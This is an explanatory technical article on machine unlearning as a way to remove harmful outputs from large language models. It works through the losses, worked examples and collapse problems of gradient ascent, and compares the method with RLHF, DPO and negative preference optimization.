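# Unlearning undesirable behaviours in large language models, compared with RLHF

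## Training by human feedback and the idea of unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that certain data, or a certain kind of behaviour, no longer shapes its output, without retraining the model from scratch. It grew out of privacy law. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), written at ByteDance, applied it to alignment, the work of making a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) behave as its developers and users want.

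The standard alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to give answers that people prefer, while unlearning trains it to avoid unwanted ones. Unlearning uses negative examples, which are prompts paired with outputs the model should not give. RLHF also needs positive examples, which show outputs the model should give. Yao and colleagues reported that unlearning produced harmful answers less often than RLHF, using about 2% of the computing time. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how each method changes a model, and both rely on the same few techniques.

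### How training changes a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (roughly 50,000 tokens in many models of the early 2020s) comes next. To write, it draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. It adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet.

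The cross-entropy loss measures how far the model still is from that. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: 0 if the model was certain, 0.69 if it gave the token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the losses on the answer's tokens add up:

$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

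Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens of the answer before the $i$-th.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ contains one slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a short way against its slope, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent (GA), which raises the loss on the chosen examples and makes those outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods start from gradient ascent.

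Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires. It freezes the model's large weight matrices, adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only the thin ones. Switching off the additions restores the original model, which is useful because RLHF has to keep that model available.

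### RLHF, stage by stage

Pretraining produces a model that continues text as it would typically continue on the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they and their team at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, using a three-step method that open-source pipelines such as *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) also follow.

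The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This stage runs a single model and needs positive examples, each of which a person has to write.

For the second stage the contractors only ranked. Each saw between four and nine outputs of the model for the same prompt and put them in order, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and from such pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer gives one number $r(x, y)$ in place of token probabilities. The loss for a pair is

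$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Behind the formula stands the Bradley-Terry model of preference: the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person would choose the first answer over the second. The signal is noisy. Contractors who labelled the same outputs agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

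The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper and needs prompts alone, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can shift the model, moves the parameters towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and the model's own answers, is

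$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ for the model that came out of the first stage. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the price matters: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model can also shrink to a handful of high-scoring answers.

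*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) counts at least four networks used at once in this training: the actor, which is the model being trained; a frozen reference copy of the SFT model, used for the penalty; the frozen reward model; and a critic, which trains alongside the actor to estimate the reward an answer will earn. The paper puts PPO's memory needs at more than three times those of supervised fine-tuning. LoRA reduces them, because the actor can serve as the reference model when its added weights are switched off. Later pipelines can also use less memory. The training system behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, loads a critic only if the chosen algorithm requires one.

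RLHF has side effects too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models scored worse on some public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call an alignment tax. They removed much of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO updates.

### Preference training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of the third stage. For any reward function, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

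$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too large to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the model's own probabilities, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

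$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO removes the separate reward model, the critic and the sampling of new answers during training. It keeps the model in training and the frozen reference, and uses the human preferences directly.

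A DPO step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. It also weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it, so a pair that the model already gets right has little effect. The weight is no mere refinement: when Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the language model could degenerate. Half of DPO, then, already pushes a model away from bad answers, though always with a better answer in view. (Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the DPO loss without the better answer.)

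### From the right to erasure to large models

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting a record from a database is easy, but the record's influence persists in the parameters of a model trained on it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang are usually credited with posing this problem as "machine unlearning" in 2015.

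Early work on unlearning had a clear standard of success, which was to match a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Exact unlearning fully meets this standard, producing a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one. Bourtoule and colleagues achieved it in 2021 by splitting the training data into shards, training one small model on each and combining their outputs. A deletion request then requires retraining only one small model, but the developer has to plan for this before training starts. Approximate unlearning directly changes the parameters of a finished model to bring it close to the retrained one. Gradient ascent is the crudest method of this kind.

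The usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained without the unwanted data, is hard to apply to large language models. Yao and colleagues name two obstacles: retraining costs too much, and the people who want to do the unlearning often can't access the training corpus. When the target is a behaviour, it is also unclear what data to leave out, because nobody can list the documents that made a model willing to give harmful advice. Success is harder to define as well, because a language model can answer in endlessly many ways, whereas an image classifier has forgotten cats when it no longer labels them correctly. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with the original on ordinary prompts, assuming that unlearning bad answers should not affect good ones.

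### Forerunners

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) had already applied gradient ascent to language models to protect privacy, in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They took GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and raised the loss on 200-token passages that the models had memorised from their training data. They measured forgetting by comparison with text outside the training data, rather than with a retrained model. A passage counted as forgotten when the model could neither continue it nor guess its next tokens any better than it did, on average, for this unseen text. The larger models lost little or nothing on general benchmarks. Unlearning many passages at once substantially harmed performance, but Jang and colleagues reduced the harm by unlearning the passages in smaller groups. The method targeted exact strings from the training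 data, so it was still a form of data deletion, like earlier unlearning work.

The idea of training a model on what it should *not* write is older and came from a stylistic problem, repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that 43% of short word sequences in one standard model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept ordinary likelihood training on the correct tokens and added a loss of $-\log(1 - p)$ on unwanted tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives such a token. This loss falls to zero as $p$ does.

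*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) came closer to alignment and called it "unlearning". Quark has GPT-2 write continuations, scores them for toxicity with a commercial classifier, sorts them into five groups by score and puts a marker for the group in front of each text. It then trains the model on all five groups, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original, and prompts it with the marker for the least toxic group when it is used. On test prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO.

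Yao and colleagues set Quark aside in a footnote, saying that it still requires positive examples. This is only partly fair, because Quark takes its positive examples from the model's own high-scoring outputs, so nobody has to write them. Quark does need an automatic scorer and a model that produces acceptable outputs often enough to learn from.

### Unlearning a behaviour

The method of Yao and colleagues starts from a forget set, a collection of negative examples. In privacy work, this set contains the data to be removed. Here, the prompts need not have appeared in the training data, and the bad outputs need not have come from the model. The examples may represent a general concept such as harmfulness, and the method must also work on similar prompts. The unlearned model's output on a bad prompt should be as different as possible from the bad answer in the forget set, but the model does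 not have to match a retrained one.

Unlearning has four goals. The first is effectiveness, which means that the model's output on prompts in the forget set should differ substantially from the bad output. How different it must be depends on the use; for a harmful prompt, any harmless text will do. The second is generalization, which means that the same should hold for unseen prompts of the same kind. The third is utility, which means that answers to normal prompts should stay as close as possible to those of the original model. To preserve utility, the method also uses normal data, which consists of harmless prompts with answers written by people or a machine. The fourth is that unlearning should take little computation, and far less than retraining.

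The second goal, generalization, distinguishes this programme from deletion. A developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful advice mainly needs the unlearning to generalize to new prompts, which someone who only wants an address removed does not need.

These goals do not include giving a good answer. Yao and colleagues assume that the developer has no positive examples and no second model that could write them, so the training signal contains no information about what a desirable reply looks like. The best one can hope for on a harmful prompt is an unrelated sentence or a string of nonsense, and the model would produce a polite refusal only by luck.

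Proponents of unlearning defend this trade-off by arguing that a developer who cannot afford much computing or people to write good answers should first stop bad output, because a bad answer does more damage than good answers can make up for. A user may ask hundreds of questions, get one harmful reply and never trust the system again. Stopping bad output is also the more direct task. If a harmful word is the most likely next token, gradient ascent lowers its probability at once, whereas RLHF lowers it indirectly over many rounds of training, until better words become more likely.

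The argument depends on nonsensical replies doing little harm. That seems right when the request is for help hiding a body. But Yao and colleagues demonstrate their method on prompts that include the question of whether thin or fat people look better, and the model's eventual reply is blank. A tactful answer exists, and a user who gets a blank reply has some reason to think the product is broken.

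Yao and colleagues argue that negative examples are easy to collect, because users report bad answers and red teams (testers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving) produce them in bulk through a process that developers can largely automate. Positive examples, by contrast, "often require hiring humans to write". That describes the first stage of RLHF well but the second less well, since InstructGPT's labellers only ranked the model's outputs in that stage. DPO can likewise train on pairs in which the model wrote both answers. Unlearning therefore saves some human writing, but less than the contrast suggests. The saving also depends on having no other model available to write refusals, an assumption that was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. In favour of Yao and colleagues' argument, ranking helps little when an unaligned model answers a harmful prompt badly every time, because the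 preferred answer in each pair is then only the less harmful of the two.

Negative examples are cheap to collect, but they also vary in usefulness. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, repeat the case for negative examples and then test it. They drew 150 random groups of 32 negative examples, unlearned each group separately from a LLaMA 2 model, and measured on three datasets how well the resulting models matched human preferences. Some groups improved the match and others made it worse. Their method selects and weights the examples that help. But they define alignment as expected reward, so the selection relies on a reward function, one of the parts of RLHF that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary.

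## How the unlearning update works

The method of Yao and colleagues is a single update that they repeat about a thousand times. It combines gradient ascent on the bad answers with two ordinary training losses. One teaches the model to answer bad prompts with unrelated text, and the other keeps its behaviour on normal prompts close to that of the original model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{nor}}$$

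The weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set how much each loss counts. With $L(x, y; \theta)$ for the cross-entropy loss on an answer, the three losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x, y) \in D_{\mathrm{fgt}}} L(x, y; \theta)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{rdn}} = \sum_{(x, \cdot) \in D_{\mathrm{fgt}}} \frac{1}{|Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}|} \sum_{y' \in Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}} L(x, y'; \theta)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{nor}} = \sum_{(x, y) \in D_{\mathrm{nor}}} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_o}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

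Here $D_{\mathrm{fgt}}$ is the forget set, $D_{\mathrm{nor}}$ the normal data, $Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}$ a set of random answers unrelated to the bad prompts, and $\theta_o$ the parameters of the original model. Because of the minus sign in $L_{\mathrm{fgt}}$, gradient descent on this term is gradient ascent on the model's loss over the forget set.

### One training step

ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the code released with the paper, shows what happens in a step. Its example removes harmful answers from OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. The negative examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe, of which the program keeps only the unsafe ones. The normal data comes from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that many people answer wrongly. With the default settings, a step goes like this:

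1. The program takes two negative examples and two normal ones.
2. It runs the current model over the negative examples, computes the loss on the answers and flips its sign.
3. It picks five answers at random from TruthfulQA, attaches each of them to both bad questions, and computes the ordinary loss on the ten resulting texts.
4. It runs the current model and a frozen copy of the original over the normal examples and compares their next-token probabilities at each position.
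5. It adds the three losses with weights 0.5, 1 and 1, computes the gradient of the sum, and moves the parameters of the current model.

The unlearning update involves neither generating answers nor scoring them, whereas RLHF's third stage does both at every step. Yao and colleagues updated all of OPT's parameters, but for the larger Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) they trained only the matrices LoRA adds.

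In the code, the pool of random answers contains TruthfulQA's *incorrect* answers as well as the correct ones, so the model partly learns to answer harmful questions with popular misconceptions about something else. The program is meant to stop early once the loss on bad answers passes 100, but it compares that limit with the negated loss, which is never positive, so the rule can't take effect. The program updates the parameters with AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. This scaling matters for one of the arguments about random mismatch.

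### Why only the answer counts

Yao and colleagues found that unlearning works much better when the loss on a negative example counts only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Each answer token is conditioned on the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

The update applies ascent only to the response, most likely because the user writes the prompt, so it contains no bad output to suppress. Ascent on the tokens of "How can I hurt people?" would use part of each update to make the model worse at predicting an ordinary English question. Conditioning on the prompt ties the change to the situation in which the bad answer occurs. The model should become less likely to write "poison" in reply to this question but still be able to use the word when answering a question about mushrooms.

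Even when the loss is restricted to the harmful answer, most of the words it covers are harmless, such as articles, pronouns and the verb "to be". The code gives every token of the answer the same weight, so gradient ascent lowers the probability of "the" as well as "poison" wherever the answer contains them. The code also divides the loss by the number of tokens, so long and short answers count equally, whereas the equation gives long answers more weight.

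### What ascent does to the next token

Before a language model produces probabilities, it produces a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary (the technical term is *logit*). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the bad answer continues with token $b$, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p_b = -z_b + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

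The slope of this loss is $p_b - 1$ in the bad token's score and $p_j$ in the score of every other token. Ascent moves each score along its slope, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$z_b \leftarrow z_b - \eta\,(1 - p_b), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq b)$$

The bad token's score falls by an amount proportional to $1 - p_b$. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its own probability, and together the rises equal the fall. Tokens that the model already favoured therefore gain the most.

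Suppose that a prompt invites an insult and that only four tokens can come next: insult A with probability 0.50, insult B with 0.30, a polite word with 0.15 and a meaningless symbol with 0.05. The forget set contains insult A. One ascent step of size 1 lowers A's score by 0.50 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Each old probability is then multiplied by $e$ to the power of its score change ($0.50 \times e^{-0.50} = 0.303$ for A, $0.30 \times e^{0.30} = 0.405$ for B, and so on), and dividing these products by their total, 0.935, gives the new probabilities. Repeating the step twice more gives the last two rows.

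| | Insult A | Insult B | Polite word | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| After two steps | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| After three steps | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

After one step, insult A is less likely, as intended, but insult B is now the most likely word. By the third step, B is more likely than A ever was, and the probability of the polite word has started to fall again. The negative example didn't show what to write instead, so the model's existing probabilities determined which word replaced A.

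*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) understates this problem. It assumes that the remaining tokens keep their proportions as the bad one disappears, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1 - p_b)$. In the example, B would then end at 0.60, the polite word at 0.30 and the symbol at 0.10. In fact, the update changes the gap between two remaining tokens' scores by $\eta$ times the difference of their probabilities, so the most likely token gains on the rest.

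This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland introduced it in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the *preferred* answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect grows as the punished output becomes less probable. In the table, the same step lowers A's score by half a point when A's probability is 0.50 and by almost a full point when it is 0.04. The updates therefore have a stronger effect as unlearning nears completion, which is one cause of collapse, in which the model gives nonsense on ordinary prompts too.

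Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested whether this happens in real models, where the alternatives number in the tens of thousands. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. They collected answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable alternatives were also the closest in meaning. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of these close alternatives. The model later broke down altogether with gradient ascent, while the alternatives stayed likely with NPO.

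In one of their examples, which resembles the two insults, the original model answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the model's probability score for that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its new answer was "She mainly writes in English." *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, gives the general reason that softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability that unlearning takes from one output has to go to others.

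Ascent can stop a model from giving harmful answers because a forget set contains many bad answers. If insult B appears in some of them, ascent also lowers the probability of B. In the example, two steps against each insult, in alternation, leave A at 0.36, B at 0.17 and the polite word highest at 0.40. A forget set works better the more of the likely bad answers it covers. The same arithmetic may explain the blank replies that Yao and colleagues obtained. Bad answers consist largely of ordinary words, so ascent penalises ordinary words too, leaving whitespace and odd symbols unpenalised.

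The example leaves out one important thing. Training doesn't move the scores directly but the parameters behind them, and the same parameters produce the scores for every prompt. Li and colleagues use a decomposition by Ren and Sutherland that makes the connection explicit. For a small step on a bad answer, the change in the log-probability of some other answer is approximately

$$\Delta \log p \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G$$

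$G$ is the push on the scores derived above, with its sign reversed because the formula describes descent. $K$ measures how similarly the two texts depend on the parameters, and $A$ accounts for the softmax. If $K$ is large, a step that makes one harmful answer less likely also makes similar answers to prompts outside the forget set less likely, which is how unlearning can generalize. But if $K$ is large between a harmful answer and a harmless one, the step makes the harmless answer less likely too. The update's other two losses exist largely to control which answers the push affects.

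### Random mismatch

Gradient ascent doesn't give the model a target answer, and the random mismatch loss partly supplies one. It pairs a bad prompt with an irrelevant answer and uses ordinary gradient descent to train the model to give that answer. The irrelevant answer is harmless and made of real sentences.

Immediately after the prompt, where the bad answer and the random answer compete for the same first token, one can calculate the joint effect. Descent on a random token $r$ raises its score by $\epsilon_2(1 - p_r)$ and lowers every other score by $\epsilon_2 p_j$. Together with ascent on the bad token $b$, the change in the score of token $j$ is

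$$(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)\, p_j \;-\; \epsilon_1 [j = b] \;+\; \epsilon_2 [j = r]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With equal weights the first term vanishes: the bad token falls, the random one rises, and all the other scores stay where they were. Yao and colleagues used 0.5 for ascent and 1 for mismatch on OPT-1.3B. If the random answer in the example happens to begin with the polite word, one step with these weights gives 0.26 for insult A, 0.28 for insult B, 0.41 for the polite word and 0.05 for the symbol. Insult B no longer profits from A's fall. For OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 they used 2 and 1 when unlearning harmful answers, and with those weights the runner-up still gains. Further into the answer the calculation no longer applies, because the preceding words differ.

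Yao and colleagues compare the loss to label smoothing, a classification technique that trains a model towards the right label mixed with a little of all the others. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) develops the comparison into a separate method that adds losses on several safe answers, in the hope that they partly redirect the gradient ascent.

#### Does it keep the model's writing intact?

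Yao and colleagues give two main reasons for random mismatch. One is that a model can stop giving a bad answer by losing the ability to write coherent text at all, instead of losing only that answer. Practice in answering bad prompts with grammatical sentences should make this less likely.

In the preprint, Yao and colleagues claim that mismatch also helps preserve utility on normal prompts, but the evidence is mixed. After unlearning harmful answers, a reward model rated all three of their models higher on these prompts with mismatch than without. After unlearning copyrighted text, it rated all three slightly lower with mismatch, and after unlearning hallucinations, it rated two of the three slightly lower. The conference version no longer makes the claim.

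Yao and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on the effect of the mismatch loss. Only two pairs of runs differ in that loss alone. Both use Llama 2, with one pair unlearning copyrighted text and the other unlearning hallucinations. With mismatch, the reward model's score on normal prompts fell from -4.66 to -4.83 in the copyright runs and rose from -2.58 to -2.10 in the hallucination runs. In all the other comparisons, the ascent weight or the learning rate changed as well. When they unlearned harmful answers from Llama 2, for example, they set the ascent weight to 0.05 without mismatch and to 2 with it, at the same learning rate. That fortyfold increase would make sense if mismatch steadies the ascent, but they left the weight unchanged in the copyright and hallucination runs.

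#### Does it help when the gradient is small?

The other reason concerns cases in which ascent barely gets going. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss on the bad answer and $g_r$ for the gradient of the loss on the random one. To first order, a step of size $\lambda$ by ascent alone raises the loss on the bad answer by

$$\lambda \|g\|^2$$

If $g$ is close to zero, very little happens. With the mismatch loss the increase becomes

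$$\lambda \|g\|^2 - \lambda\, g \cdot g_r$$

Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can still make progress even if $g$ is tiny, as long as the random answer's gradient points in the opposite direction. They hope some randomly chosen answers will meet this condition.

As stated, the argument is weaker than it seems, because the new term also contains $g$ and its size can't exceed $\lambda \|g\| \|g_r\|$. The contribution of mismatch therefore goes to zero as $g$ does, but in proportion to $\|g\|$, while that of ascent shrinks in proportion to $\|g\|^2$. If $\|g\|$ is 0.01, $\|g_r\|$ is 1 and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, ascent contributes $0.0001\lambda$ and mismatch contributes $0.01\lambda$, a hundred times as much. So mismatch helps when the gradient is small but has no first-order effect when it is zero.

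The derivation for single tokens shows that this case arises when the model gives the bad token a probability of almost 1, as it might with a memorised passage, because ascent's push on the scores then almost vanishes. Suppose the probability is 0.99 and the rest is spread thinly over many tokens. One ascent step of size 1 on the scores lowers it only to 0.9899. One mismatch step of the same size lowers it to about 0.974, after which ascent has a larger effect. Any other token can serve as the random answer here, because training towards it lowers the bad token's probability whenever the bad token is the most likely one.

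Training the model towards the polite word can raise the bad token's probability if that token is no longer the most likely one. In the last row of the table, insult B has a probability of 0.75 and insult A 0.04. With further training, the polite word gains probability mostly from B, and A rises slightly, to about 0.05. This matters little in practice, since the aim is to be rid of both insults, but it shows that the first-order formula tracks only one bad token.

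The argument also assumes that the step is proportional to the gradient, but in practice AdamW rescales it. If the gradients are uniformly small, AdamW enlarges the steps to roughly their usual size, so ascent alone is much less stuck than the formula implies. The case for random mismatch then rests mostly on its other effect, which is to give the model something coherent to move towards.

### Staying close to the original model

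Yao and colleagues expected a large model to have enough capacity to tolerate a method as crude as gradient ascent, but found it harder to preserve answers to normal prompts than to remove bad answers. The third loss addresses this by comparing the current model with the original on normal data.

They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on normal answers, but it did not preserve utility well. A plausible reason is that such training specifies only one correct next token per position and leaves the model free to redistribute probability among the others. The KL term compares the whole distribution, tens of thousands of probabilities at each position, so it carries far more information about how the original model behaved. A descent step on this term changes each token's score in proportion to $p_{o,j} - p_j$, the original model's probability for the token minus the current one. The term has no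 effect at the first step, when the two models are identical. Once the other losses have changed the model, its effect on each score grows as that token's probability drifts further from the original.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters. Yao and colleagues put the original first, which makes it the *forward* KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_j p_{o,j} \log \frac{p_{o,j}}{p_{\theta,j}}$$

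The sum weights each token's logarithm by the token's probability under the original model. If the original gave a token substantial probability and the new model gives it almost none, the logarithm is large and the token adds heavily to the loss. To keep the loss low, the new model must therefore keep giving probability to every token that was likely under the original. The reverse KL swaps the two models, so the new model's probabilities become the weights. A token that the new model has dropped then has a weight near zero and adds little to the loss.

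Suppose the original model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the new model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If the second word's probability falls further, to 0.0001, the forward KL more than doubles to 3.91, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 and stays below 0.694 even as the probability approaches zero. The forward KL is therefore the natural choice for a method whose main danger is losing abilities.

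Forward KL penalises new nonsense only lightly, so long as the old answers remain likely. If the original model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.0001 and the new model raises it to 0.10, the forward KL is only 0.10, while the reverse KL is 0.60. Forward KL also compares the models only on the fixed texts in the normal data. Once the new model writes its own answer and departs from those texts, nothing has directly constrained what it writes next.

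ByteDance's released code replaces the forward KL with $-\sum_j p_{o,j} \log p_{\theta,j}$. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the original model, so the gradient is the same, but the printed loss doesn't start at zero. The code also includes the question's tokens in the average, while the equation counts only the answer's.

RLHF's penalty is a reverse KL, with the new model first, because it averages over answers that the model in training has just written. The penalty is large when the new model writes something to which the SFT model gave a low probability. It is relatively small when the new model drops some of the SFT model's answers, which is partly the purpose of the training, since the reward is supposed to favour some answers over others. Estimating the penalty requires new samples throughout training. Forward KL needs only existing text and both models' probabilities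 on it, so it suits a method that avoids generating text.

RLHF and the unlearning update also apply their penalties to different prompts. RLHF applies its penalty to the same prompts as the reward, so a model learning to handle a harmful question is still penalised for drifting from its earlier answers to that question. The unlearning update applies its KL term only to normal prompts, because on bad prompts the developer wants to remove the original model's behaviour. For a prompt that resembles both sets or neither, such as a doctor's question about lethal doses, the outcome depends on whether unlearning on bad prompts or the KL term has the stronger effect on the parameters they share.

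## Why gradient ascent ruins a model and how later objectives prevent it

Gradient descent's updates shrink as the loss falls, but gradient ascent's updates are largest when the bad token's probability is already near zero. The loss also has no maximum. It reaches 23 when that probability is one in ten billion, and another step always raises it further.

Those extra steps hardly change what the model writes on a bad prompt, since a token with a probability of one in ten billion almost never appears, but they still move parameters that the answers to other prompts depend on. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse mainly to this movement. It shows that in a simple linear classifier, each ascent step has a constant size even on examples the classifier has already unlearned, so the model drifts away at a steady speed for as long as training lasts.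 *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) likewise attributes exploding gradients and collapse to the loss having no upper bound.

### A run that went too far

Yao and colleagues encountered this problem while designing their method, when they applied gradient ascent alone to OPT-1.3B, without the mismatch loss or the KL term. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60. If that is an average per token, as in the released code, the model gave a typical token of those answers a probability of around $10^{-26}$. It still responded abusively to a request for insults about smelly hair, because a high loss means only that the model won't write the particular answers in the forget set, and it could still write other harmful ones.

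Unlearning continued to about 1,000 batches. The model stopped giving harmful answers and produced whitespace or fragments instead, but its answers to ordinary questions also got worse. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it repeated "### Answer:". When asked which country has less obesity than China, it said China had a population of over two billion. The damage was uneven, since the second reply was at least a sentence, and a model as weak as OPT-1.3B might have got the question wrong anyway.

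A developer who uses ascent alone would therefore have to stop between 200 and 1,000 batches, and could not tell from the loss when to do so. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difficulty on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. The best stopping point varied from case to case, with no pattern they could discern.

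### Negative preference optimization

DPO already contains a push away from bad answers that weakens as it takes effect, and Zhang and colleagues isolated it. The DPO loss compares how far the better and the worse answer have moved from their probabilities under the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A negative example has no better answer, so they dropped that term. This amounts to comparing the bad answer with an imaginary better one whose probability never changes. Rescaled by a constant, the result is the loss of negative preference optimization (NPO):

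$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As the bad answer becomes less likely, this loss falls towards zero but never below it. The 1 inside the last logarithm creates this lower bound. Without the 1, the expression would equal twice the gradient ascent loss plus a constant, so it could fall indefinitely.

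Write $u$ for $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the change in the answer's log-probability since the start. The slope of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta u})$ in $u$ is $2e^{\beta u}/(1 + e^{\beta u})$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta}$$

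Gradient ascent has the same gradient with $W$ fixed at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the NPO weight develops like this:

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight under gradient ascent | Weight under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
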